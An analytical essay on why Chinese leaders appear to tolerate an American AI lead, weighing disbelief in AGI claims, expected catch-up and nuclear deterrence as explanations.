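In spring 2025, Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked a panel at CNAS why AI hadn't already done more to destabilise relations between the United States and China. He said that if he were Xi and heard what the leading laboratories were saying, he would find even a tenuous American lead "nearly intolerable". According to Rinehart, the panel largely left the question unanswered.

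Rinehart argues that Chinese leaders care more about putting AI to use than about AGI. On this view, Xi can tolerate the American lead because he doesn't believe what the laboratories say about AGI. This fits China's plans and Xi's speeches. Disbelief would also be reasonable, since American AI companies have been raising enormous sums and Xi may assume that their predictions are partly sales talk.

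He may also expect China to catch up. Chinese companies have repeatedly come close to matching the best American models within months, and they can learn from published research and from the American models themselves. That expectation would make an American lead tolerable as long as it stayed short, and would also help explain why Beijing is willing to wait for Chinese chips.

Alternatively, Xi may find the lead intolerable but think that war would be worse. In the worked example, even a government certain of losing everything to its rival's AGI could do better to wait if a nuclear war would be destructive enough. So the absence of an attack is almost no evidence that Chinese leaders doubt AGI. A government that feared its rival's AGI but dared not attack could still buy every H200 on offer, pool its computing power and press for a joint slowdown. China has done little of this, which is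 better evidence of doubt because deterrence alone can't explain it.

Chinese leaders may be hiding their alarm, as Kennedy hid his inquiry about China's bomb. They seem to worry more in private than in public, judging by Bloomberg's reports about Mythos in August 2026, but those reports described fear of hacking. Leaders who feared permanent defeat would probably prepare on a scale that is hard to hide.

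Disbelief and confidence in catching up are the best explanations, and they probably reinforce each other. But a dramatic enough demonstration could end the disbelief, and a widening gap would end the confidence. Xi could lose both at about the same time if an American model visibly began to improve itself and Chinese companies could no longer keep up. Fear of American retaliation would then be the main thing keeping him from attacking.
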